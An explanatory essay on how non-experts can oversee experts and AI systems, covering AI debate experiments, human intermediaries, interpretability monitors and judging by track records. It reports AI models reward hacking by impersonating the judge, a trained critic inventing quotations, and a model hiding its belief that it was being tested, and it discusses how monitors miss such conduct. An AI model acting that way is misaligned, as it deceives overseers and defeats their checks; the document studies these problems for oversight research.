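Suppose claim H starts with an even chance of being true and expert X is right 80% of the time. X's support raises the odds to 4 to 1. Support from an equally reliable, independent expert Y raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If Y just follows X, the odds stay at 4 to 1, because Y would have agreed whether X was right or wrong.

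In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general. It may fail, for example, when followers choose their guru well. If a hundred careful engineers each decide to rely on the same specialist, their choices are evidence that the specialist is good, even if none of them has checked this particular claim.

Copies of one AI model are much like the guru's followers. They share the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, so they share whatever mistakes it learned. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so asking several copies can average out a slip in arithmetic, but it won't correct a false belief that every copy holds. Models from different companies probably differ more, though they learn from much of the same text.

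### How AI debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to get useful disagreement from AI systems, even from copies of the same model.

1. A judge receives a question with two possible answers. The judge may be a person or a weaker model.
2. Two equally capable models each defend one answer.
3. They present arguments and reply to each other for a fixed number of rounds.
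4. The judge picks a winner. If developers are using the debate for training, the winner gets the reward.

The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. A model that wrongly claims the firewall blocks all outside access has to defend every part of it, while its opponent only needs to point to one setting that lets outsiders in. The judge can check that setting without understanding the whole network.

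Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people made many of their mistakes in an early consultancy experiment because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

### The 2024 experiments

The best early results came from tasks where the debaters could see something the judge could not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters had read a text containing the answer and the judge had not. Debate helped both human and model judges, and it helped more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

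Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks with model judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant had to defend a randomly chosen answer. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when judge and debaters had the same information.

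Part of the early success may therefore have come from debaters finding relevant passages for the judge. This helps, but an overseer who lacks the system's competence may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them. The comparison with consultancy also favored debate, because a consultant who must defend a random answer is wrong half the time, while a real adviser usually gives the answer they believe.

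### Human judges and model judges in 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people and models as judges on the same questions, which covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges first chose between two statements, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the subject.

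| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people voting, debate | 43% | 63% |
| Groups of people voting by confidence, debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, debate | 72% | 48% |

The people who read debates improved by 16 points, but they started below chance, and tossing a coin would have improved their score by about nine. Their final 58% is only nine points above the consultancy group's 49%, and with fewer than a hundred people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and had no specialists check them.

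The models started with much higher scores, probably because they already knew many of the facts. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This may explain why people gained more than most models, and it is encouraging for overseers who know little.

Confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than when people checked code. Across the individual and group experiments, 61% of people's judgements after a debate were right. Among judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. An overseer could act on these and send the rest to a specialist, but they made up only 28% of the total.

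Discussion after the debate didn't improve people's accuracy, which stayed at about 62 or 63%. Among model judges, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% after discussion in panels of seven drawn from five different models and assigned different personas, but fell from 51% to 48% in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the panels of copies, members in the minority often gave in to the majority, and they did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The researchers had told some copies to start from false beliefs, so these figures don't measure how often copies would share an error naturally. The results are still a reason why an overseer should collect separate votes before letting copies talk.

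### When a critic helps

An overseer doesn't have to assign anyone to defend a wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve a problem, then had the same model act as a critic and say whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged the solution. The problems were programming tasks and abstract visual puzzles, and the judge could see everything the critic saw. They compared this with a consultant that defended its own solution, which is a fairer comparison than a consultant made to defend a random one.

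In three of five pairings of strong model and judge, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points under the main instructions. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong ones. In the other two pairings, the critic made almost no difference.

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference by two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the two pairings that failed, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and judges did much less checking once they could read a critic's opinion. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings, and the three that succeeded also involved the most capable models.

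One independent critique was enough, because further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. So the accountant could ask a second agent for a single critique of the late-fee program. Planting faults in the program would test whether the critic finds any that the accountant misses, and whether the accountant checks the critic's objections or just believes them.

### Training models through debate

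If developers reward a model for winning debates, it can also learn how to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite deciding the rewards. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

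Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer with the critic, which matters more than the higher peak because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

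The critic also learned bad habits. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, so the researchers imposed limits of up to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by not letting it reason before answering, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply helped in this case, although Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from replies. Replies may help more when training has taught the critic to make false claims.

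Kenton and colleagues think models in a debate will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also tried rewarding a critic only for convincing the judge of the truth, but the critic learned slowly. So a weak judge may be hard to convince even when truth has an advantage in principle.

### Errors hidden in long arguments

In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a model defends a false answer with an argument so long that its opponent is unlikely to find the error. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent suspects a mistake but has time to check only 20 steps, so it has a 2% chance of finding the bad one. If it fails, the judge sees a long argument with no specific objection, which is also what the judge would see if the argument were sound. The dishonest side doesn't need to know where the error is, and in such cases a false answer may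 be easier to defend than to refute.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a reply. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true and doesn't have to locate the error. The prover can dispute an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate then moves to that claim. This continues until the claim is simple enough for the judge to check.

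Suppose the estimator gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being right. If the conclusion depends on every step and errors in the steps are independent, its chance of being right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimator can therefore judge the conclusion to be probably wrong without identifying a wrong step.

The example also shows why the method must assume stability. If the estimator had given each step 99.99%, the conclusion's chance would have been about 90%. Hardly anyone could say which estimate was better, yet the verdict depends on which one is used. The mathematical guarantee applies only when small changes in the estimates don't change the verdict, so the honest side needs an argument that is stable in this way. An argument with several independent lines of support may be stable, because the conclusion can survive the loss of one, but a single long chain of steps may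 not be, even if its conclusion is true. The guarantee also requires the judge to get the simplest claims right, and developers who want to use it must find training that produces debaters who play well.

### When the judge rewards persuasion

Debate rewards whichever side convinces the judge, and AI systems are already very convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject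 did. AI shifted views by 4.6 points more than that.

In a later experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and a conversation with AI raised it by about 21 pence.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more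 likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading doesn't help much in AI training, where the judge gives a verdict straight away and the model learns from it.

These people heard only one side, so the experiment is better evidence about consultancy than about debate. An opponent could have challenged false claims, though perhaps not all of them in a short reply. The rewritten arguments in Liu and colleagues' detective stories gained votes despite an opponent's reply, so opposition doesn't cancel out rhetoric. More persuasive debaters did lead to better verdicts in the 2024 experiment with a hidden text, probably because the text gave the honest side better evidence. Greater persuasive skill should help an overseer only if it helps the correct side more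 than the incorrect one.

Short word limits are a sensible precaution, given what Hackenburg and colleagues found about the volume of claims and what happened when DeepMind's critic had no limit. But such limits may stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

The accountant may do better to ask for a demonstration than to read more arguments. The specialist who fears a leak could try to open the customer list from a laptop outside the company, while the other specialist watches. If the list opens, the accountant can see who was right without understanding firewalls. If it doesn't, the accountant still can't tell who is right, because a more skilled attacker might get in.

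## Working through intermediaries

The accountant who could not follow two specialists' argument about a firewall could hire a go-between who knows enough about networks to question the specialists and enough about the business to estimate what a leak would cost. The accountant would then no longer have to judge the technical claims, but would have to trust the go-between to report them accurately. This is risky because someone who understands only the business side will rarely notice when a technical claim is misreported.

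How well oversight through an intermediary works depends on what the intermediary can find out about the expert's work, and on whether anyone checks what the intermediary passes on. Sociologists have followed intermediaries for years in a university's laboratories and in a Dutch police station.

### Safety coordinators in university laboratories

*Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) describes an American research university, given the name Eastern, that has more than 500 laboratories. From 2001 to 2007, a research team sat in on meetings, watched laboratory work and interviewed staff as the university introduced a new safety system. They traced more than 30 questions about the rules, each from when it was raised until it was settled.

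For about fifty years, Eastern had left safety to specialists in areas such as radiation, biological hazards and chemicals, who advised each laboratory separately. In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected the university for five days and recorded more than 3,000 violations. Both sides considered all of them minor except one, which was that laboratories had no uniform practices and nobody could show who was responsible for what. Eastern agreed to build a management system that made scientists responsible for following the rules and gave each department a coordinator to help them, though some small departments shared one.

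The coordinators had worked in laboratories but lacked the specialists' training. They inspected laboratories, answered scientists' questions and persuaded scientists to fix problems. At first they often had no answers. For example, city rules required clear corridors, and scientists with freezers outside their doors asked how many feet had to be clear. The university's safety specialist could judge any particular corridor from experience but couldn't give a number. The question was urgent because a city inspector had recently emptied a building until its corridors were clear enough, and an interruption like that can destroy an experiment.

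Most specialists ignored the coordinators or regarded them as unqualified. "Do you think they will ever be able to do my job?" one asked the researchers. So the coordinators began to meet every week, compare what they had heard, and ask anyone else who might know.

### What can go down the drain

The coordinators' longest investigation began when a researcher asked what scientists could pour down a laboratory sink. The existing advice was contradictory. One specialist had said that laboratories must sterilise animal waste with bleach, that some animals' blood could go down the drain, and that bleach could not. A coordinator's spouse told them that a 10% bleach solution was strong enough. Laboratories soaked blood for between one and 30 minutes, and after searching the web and asking more specialists, the coordinators settled on 20 minutes.

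They then discovered that some scientists were pouring chemicals down the drain because they believed equipment in the basement would purify them. The coordinators called this "alchemy in the basement". One of them found out through a contact in the facilities department where the pipes went. One old building used to have its own treatment system, so the specialists had allowed scientists there to pour away more. Several buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralised acid, but later renovations had removed some tanks and disconnected others. The specialists had never explained that their advice depended on the building. Scientists who moved to new laboratories kept their old habits and taught them to younger colleagues.

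No one at Eastern had known all of this. The coordinators pieced it together and pressed for one rule for the whole university. A sticker above the sinks now lists 11 kinds of substance that can go down the drain, and everything else goes into bottles for a waste contractor. The specialists objected that no single rule could suit every laboratory and that this one would create unnecessary waste. The coordinators accepted the waste to get a rule that people would follow.

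In the seventh year after the agreement, the EPA inspected Eastern again and declared it compliant. That is fairly good evidence that intermediaries without specialist training can help get experts to follow rules. It is weaker evidence that they made the laboratories safer, since Eastern had no record of spills or leaks even before 1999. Huising and Silbey also chose a university whose leaders were unusually committed to the project and spent heavily on it.

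They identify three conditions that made the coordinators' work possible. Outside inspectors were going to return, the coordinators had plenty of unscheduled time, and their managers left them free to ask anyone for help and to argue with the central safety office. But managers who kept their distance did not see how the system worked. Senior administrators praised the best coordinators as creative and technically strong but missed how much they depended on one another. Another university could therefore copy the job description without setting up the weekly meetings.

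### What a simplified language leaves out

The sticker let scientists and safety staff coordinate without sharing much understanding of chemistry, law or plumbing. The historian of science Peter Galison called such arrangements trading zones, drawing on anthropologists' studies of how peoples with different languages and customs trade. Two groups can agree how much salt buys a length of cloth even if the cloth is sacred to one and ordinary to the other. They may develop a pidgin, a simplified language used only for that trade, which can grow into a full language if contact continues.

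Galison used the idea to explain how physicists and engineers developed radar together. Both groups worked with "equivalent circuits", simple circuits that behave like a more complicated device. The physicists connected them to their theory of electromagnetic fields, while the engineers treated them as an extension of their radio tools. The two groups could use the circuits to build radar without agreeing on what the circuits meant.

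This suggests that overseers can coordinate with experts while understanding little of their theory. But a simplified language keeps only what the two sides need for their usual business. It tends to lose the reasons for a statement, the conditions under which it holds and how sure anyone is of it. At Eastern, the advice that acid could go down the drain reached new buildings without the condition that the building have a working tank.

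The sticker leaves out reasons and conditions too, but the coordinators made it strict enough to be safe in buildings without tanks. Someone who follows it in a building with a tank only fills an extra bottle. Overseers who have to rely on a simplified rule can choose one that does little harm when someone applies it in the wrong place.

A shared vocabulary can also hide a disagreement. During the development of magnetic resonance imaging, surgeons saw a lesion on a scan where an engineer who knew the machine would have seen an artifact of how the surgeons were using it. Both could have called the same spot bright. It took someone who knew both physics and surgery to notice the problem and work out a better procedure. A go-between with interactional expertise in both fields might do the same, if they keep that knowledge up to date.

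### Police staff who explained an algorithm

Eastern's coordinators could trace a pipe or ask a scientist what was in a bottle, but go-betweens who translate an algorithm's output may have nothing comparable to inspect. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) reports a study of such a case, done with Huysman and Sergeeva and also published as the journal article *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*. From October 2016 to April 2019, Waardenburg spent 565 hours observing staff at a police station in a large Dutch city and conducted 33 interviews.

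The Dutch police built a Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to predict burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes. It divided the country into small squares and used three years of data on each, with 47 variables such as the average house price and the time since the last burglary. A map showed the squares in darker colours where the predicted risk was higher. One of the managers who decided where to send patrols told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." These managers did not use the map themselves.

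The intelligence officers, a department of about 15 people, therefore had to explain the predictions. Despite its title, this was a low-status office job that had mostly involved searching databases for police officers. The data scientists who had built CAS wanted them to explain why it predicted a crime in a given place, and assumed they could do this without knowing how it worked. Waardenburg divides the officers' later work into three roles.

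| Role | What the intelligence officers did | What the managers received |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Made 168 menu selections a week and copied out every prediction | A long list with no reasons |
| Interpreter | Searched police records for explanations, asked police officers about each area, and deleted predictions that made no sense to them | Five time slots and two places, with advice and sometimes possible suspects |
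| Curator | Looked for patterns with their own spreadsheet tool and sometimes checked them against CAS | One slide with a recommendation and no source |

The managers found the long lists useless, so the intelligence officers asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons behind each prediction. One officer said even the top three variables would help. The data scientists replied that the patterns were too complex for this and sent a list of all the variables.

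That answer is questionable, because CAS used logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If recent burglaries added 1.2 to a square's total and house prices added 0.3, the data scientists could have reported those two numbers. They would have shown what made the square dark, though not why burglars chose the area, and such numbers can mislead when variables overlap. Waardenburg treats the system as opaque in practice even to its makers, because of the amount of data and number of predictions. Some of the opacity may instead have come from how little the two groups worked together.

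The intelligence officers worked out for themselves why CAS often predicted burglaries in the morning. People who had been out all day would report a burglary as happening between, say, 8:00 and 18:00, and the officers concluded that CAS counted it as 8:00. When they suggested a better calculation, the data scientists insisted that theirs was the only scientifically proven method. When another officer pointed out that CAS was predicting car break-ins where cars were not allowed, a data scientist answered that the place really was a parking area.

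The intelligence officers got further with the police. They printed out predictions, sat down with police officers and asked about locks, parking and street lighting. Managers told them to keep their reports as short as possible, so they cut the average of 28 time slots to five and the 56 places to two. Around this time the station won a national award because burglaries had fallen by 47% in a year. The managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, though Waardenburg notes that criminals may have been moving from burglary to cybercrime. The managers also set aside about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings for the intelligence officers' advice.

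By the end of the study, the officers trusted their own searches more than CAS. Their spreadsheet tool sorted past crimes but made no predictions, so the officers made their own. The managers did not know this, and the data scientists still believed that the officers were making CAS useful to the police. The head of the intelligence department thought that managers needed a clear recommendation and should not have to hear about the tools behind it. At meetings, the managers looked at their phones during the explanations and then usually followed the officers' advice. Replacing the predictions was probably not limited to one station, because Waardenburg heard intelligence officers at regional and national meetings agree that they needed to do it.

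### How a go-between takes over

The trouble started because the intelligence officers could not check the predictions. They did not know why a square was dark, so they could not tell whether it was a sound warning or a side effect of how CAS recorded time.

The managers still wanted explanations, so the officers used their own judgement to supply them. They might mention outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for former prisoners. These details made the advice more convincing, though they could be true of the area without having anything to do with the prediction.

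The officers then began deciding what the managers saw. A manager who receives two of 56 places cannot consider the other 54. Once the managers were used to a slide without sources, the officers could replace everything behind it without changing the slide itself.

None of this required bad faith, and the officers' advice may have been better than the algorithm's, though nobody compared them. But the managers were wrong about what they were relying on. If they believed that CAS had reduced burglaries, they might have kept the software and reassigned the officers whose advice they were following.

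Eastern's coordinators also filled gaps with their own judgement, for example when they chose 20 minutes for bleach, and their managers did not see how they worked. But they could compare many accounts, and EPA inspectors would eventually visit the laboratories without relying on the coordinators' reports. The police managers had no such outside check, and were in much the same position as the FAA when Boeing's designees did not pass on their concerns. A simple check would have been to pick five of the original predictions each month and ask what had happened to them.

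### Models that report on other models

People cannot read everything AI systems produce, so overseers increasingly use other models as intermediaries. For example, when Claude searched the research agents' transcripts for cheating, it determined which ones looked suspicious enough to count. A model that summarises or grades another's work can misreport it, as a person can, and the overseer is unlikely to see whatever it omits.

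*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes a more ambitious intermediary. Developers would train a model on a large collection of experiments on another AI system, then on oversight tasks with verified answers, and finally to answer plain questions about that system. An overseer could ask whether the system deliberately underperforms in some situations or has an aim it would not admit to. The model would turn the question into a testable criterion and produce data that meets it, in a way that gives the overseer good reason to trust the result.

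The criterion may fail to match the question, just as a Lean statement may fail to match the theorem. Suppose the overseer asks whether a chatbot treats people differently once it guesses their age. The assistant might compare the length of the chatbot's answers to young and old users and find no difference, even though older users get worse medical advice. The overseer can catch this without technical knowledge by comparing the criterion with the question.

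An assistant that reads only what a model writes will also miss anything the model does not put into words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this may become more common as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), has shifted from trying to explain models completely towards tools that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

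Some of these tools translate a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original.

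Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. An overseer who read only the model's answers would have missed this, and might have taken good behaviour during a test as a sign of how the model would behave elsewhere.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason for caution is that training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the numbers, not directly for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training anyway, but still checked their main findings by other methods. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says more broadly that many ways of monitoring AI are new and their limits poorly understood.

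A monitor used as the primary line of defence also has to detect rare events. Suppose a model takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct, and it misses ten harmful actions. The same monitor could be more useful after an incident, when investigators already know that something went wrong and can compare its output with other evidence.

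### Testing a translator

An overseer who cannot read the original can still test a translation by planting something in the original and checking whether the translation reveals it. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden aim and see whether someone using the translator finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test by having AI agents investigate a model that its makers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the translator did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the misbehaviour. A fair test should also include unmodified models, to count false alarms.

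Researchers can also use questions with a predictable intermediate step. To name the currency of the country whose capital is Oslo, a model will probably represent Norway before it reaches the krone. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved tool for reading out a model's internal concepts finds such steps more reliably than earlier versions. The method includes filtering out words that look like noise. This is sensible, but like the intelligence officers who deleted the predictions that made no sense to them, researchers may occasionally discard a strange reading that is the important one.

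Translating the text back into numbers, as the two copies of Claude do, shows whether information survived, but not whether the words mean what a reader thinks they mean. If one copy wrote "nurse" whenever the user was a pilot, and the other learned to reverse this, the second copy would recover the numbers perfectly and every reader would be misled. Both copies start out using words in the ordinary way, which makes such a code less likely, but nothing in the reward penalizes it. One test would be to paraphrase the description before the second copy sees it. If the recovered numbers are then much less accurate, some of the information was probably in the choice of words and not in their meaning.

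An explanation should also predict how a system's output will change when its input does. If the translator reports that a model suspects it is being tested because the email addresses look fake, researchers can substitute realistic ones and see whether the suspicion disappears. The police could have done the same with CAS. If an intelligence officer said that a square was dark because of recent burglaries, a data scientist could have removed those burglaries from the data and run the system again.

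The simplest way to test an intermediary is to change the original and see whether the report changes. The police managers could have asked the data scientists to shuffle the squares on one week's map without telling the intelligence officers. The managers would then have discarded that week's advice so that no patrols went to the wrong place. If the officers had recommended the same streets as usual, the managers would have learned that the advice did not come from the map. They still would not have known whether the officers or the algorithm made better predictions.

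## Judging by results

The police managers could have found out whether the officers or the algorithm made better predictions without understanding how either made them. They could have collected both sets of predictions each week, sealed them, and later compared them with reported burglaries. The predictions would have had to stay sealed because a patrol that scared off a burglar would make a correct prediction look wrong.

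An overseer who can't do the work can sometimes judge it by its results. A patient can tell whether the pain has gone, and a town can see whether its bridge still stands. But results are reliable only under certain conditions. The overseer needs many trials, since a few successes may be luck. Failures have to appear soon, and where the overseer can see them. The product has to stay much the same, or its past results will be a poor guide to how it will perform. Mistakes have to be tolerable, because nobody can build up a record without making some. And nobody should be able to improve the measured results without improving the work.

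Burglary predictions meet most of these conditions. A new airliner seems to fail the first, because a regulator has to decide whether it is safe before it carries any passengers.

### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA requires each safety-critical system on an airliner to average at least a billion flight hours between failures. Downer points out that a test of that length would take more than 114,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and finishing without a failure would not prove that the system meets the requirement, because a system that fails twice as often as the rule allows has about a 14% chance of doing the same.

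Engineers get round this with redundancy, which means adding spare parts that can take over when others fail. Suppose a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over a given period, and its spare has the same chance. The chance that both fail is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

or 1 in 100 million. Engineers can therefore test each part to a level they can reach and calculate the rest.

As with the three advisers, the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes several that were not. In 1982 a Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash near Indonesia and lost all four engines, which restarted only after the plane had sunk below the ash cloud. The industry had thought losing every engine so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as a faulty instrument. In 1996 the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket produced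 a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Its identical backup shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke apart. On one Lockheed airliner, all three engines failed because the same maintenance staff had left the same seals out of each.

Even a one in a million chance of something disabling both the part and its spare makes losing both about 100 times more likely than the multiplication suggests. Engineers could measure this by testing the two together, but that would take the impossibly long test that redundancy was supposed to avoid. They can also design the spare differently from the part, which experiments suggest makes a system safer than an identical spare would, but less safe than if the two failed independently.

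Spare parts can also add dangers. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster per flight is 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four, because the extra engines raise the chance of an explosion by more than they lower the chance of losing all power.

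A developer who backs up an AI monitor with a copy of that monitor has the same problem as the rocket's engineers, because the copy will probably miss most of the harmful actions the original misses.

### Why airliners are easier to predict than reactors

Airliners turn out to be about as reliable as the FAA predicts, which is odd if these calculations are so doubtful. Downer's explanation is that each new airliner is similar to earlier ones, which have flown for many millions of hours. Regulators know how often the earlier systems failed, so they mainly have to judge whether the changes will make the new airliner less reliable.

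Manufacturers make this easier by changing little. They adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades, although both promised large fuel savings. They also learn from crashes. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that cracks had started at the corners of the rectangular windows. Pressure tests had not revealed the weakness, and airliners now have rounded windows.

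Concorde had no such history. Only 14 entered service, and they had unusual wings, new alloys and a much higher cruising altitude. Concorde had a perfect safety record until one crashed near Paris in July 2000. But it made only about 50,000 flights in its whole career, and even that many without a crash could not have ruled out a rate of one crash in 17,000. Downer calculates that the single crash made Concorde roughly ten times less reliable than conventional airliners, though one crash is too few to estimate the rate precisely.

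Nuclear reactors are in a similar position. The world had about 400 working commercial reactors in 2011. Even if all had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, they would have logged only about a tenth of the hours needed to demonstrate the reliability regulators require. Reactor designs also vary widely. Some use boiling water and others gas, for example, and builders adapt even similar reactors to local earthquake and flood risks.

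After the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters, nuclear experts stressed how different those reactors were from others. Downer replies that if an accident at one plant is little evidence about the safety of the rest, then so are years without accidents. Nuclear regulators therefore have to rely on tests and calculations, which contain hidden assumptions. Downer cites estimates of roughly one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, a far higher rate than official assessments predicted. At a rate of one in 3,000, a world with 400 reactors would have a serious meltdown about every seven or eight years.

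A long record is useful only if the new product is similar to the old one, and someone has to judge whether it is. Downer explains in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulators can require more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but they can't define a light modification exactly. According to the University of Michigan, the 737 MAX benefited from a process that assumed new 737s were largely the same as approved ones. But earlier 737s didn't have MCAS, so their long record provided no evidence about it.

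### What 10,000 clean runs show

Suppose a company runs an AI model on 10,000 independent tasks and finds no failures. If the model's chance of failing each task is *p*, its chance of completing all of them is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, so the company can be 95% confident only that the model fails no more than about 3 tasks in 10,000. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day would fail about 300 of them.

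By the same calculation, after *n* clean runs the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million therefore takes about three million clean runs.

The real limit on the failure rate is often higher. If the 10,000 tasks are really 100 customer letters with small changes of wording, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tasks, and the failure rate could be as high as 3%. If the people checking the work notice only 40% of failures, the limit rises from 3 to 7.5 in 10,000. A clean record sets no limit on the rate of defects that they never notice.

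This track record, like any model's, covers only one version doing one kind of task. After an update, comparing the two versions on old tasks helps but may miss differences that appear only on new ones. Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, so clean runs in ordinary use are better evidence than those in tests.

Some track records grow slowly. The accountant's late-fee program runs once a month, so ten years without an error would be only 120 runs, which is compatible with an average of one error every 40 months. The 40 or so fees in each run don't count as separate trials, because one interrupted run can double-charge 25 customers at once.

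### Which uses of AI resemble airliners

Some uses of AI produce a record that a non-expert can rely on, and others produce almost none. The table gives four examples.

| Use of AI | Trials | When failures appear | Cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading amounts from invoices | Thousands a day | Within days, when totals don't match | Staff correct the invoice |
| Advising patients about symptoms | Thousands a day | Often months later, and patients may not blame the advice | One person may be seriously ill |
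| Running a power grid in a national emergency | A few in a decade | At once | Millions lose power |
| Judging whether a more capable AI model is safe | A few a year | After release, if at all | Possibly beyond repair |

Reading invoices is like flying airliners, except that mistakes do much less harm, so an overseer can start with a small batch, count the errors and expand if there are few. The power grid and the safety judgement are like reactors. Engineers can simulate thousands of emergencies, but the simulations include only dangers that somebody thought of.

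Medical advice is given often enough to judge by results, but its failures are hard to see. An overseer could get a better record of them by contacting a random sample of patients six months after they received advice and having doctors review what happened. This costs money but requires no understanding of how the model works. It would make medical advice more like aviation, where investigators follow up every crash.

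Whether overseers can judge a system by its results also depends on where people use it. An agent that writes code for a shop's website makes frequent mistakes that do little harm. If the same agent wrote the emergency shutdown code for a chemical plant, its record on websites would not show that the shutdown code works.

### Learning alignment by trial and error

Plans to automate alignment research make the last row of the table central to AI safety. Under these plans, each generation of AI agents would help to show that the next is safe, and people would gradually hand over more of the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that this research lacks a safe way to learn from mistakes.

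Researchers can make a model more capable by training it, measuring it on a benchmark and adjusting the training. They can't test its safety as directly, because that would mean giving a powerful model the chance to do serious harm. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. Later experiments can expose such a misjudgement in physics, but in alignment an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake.

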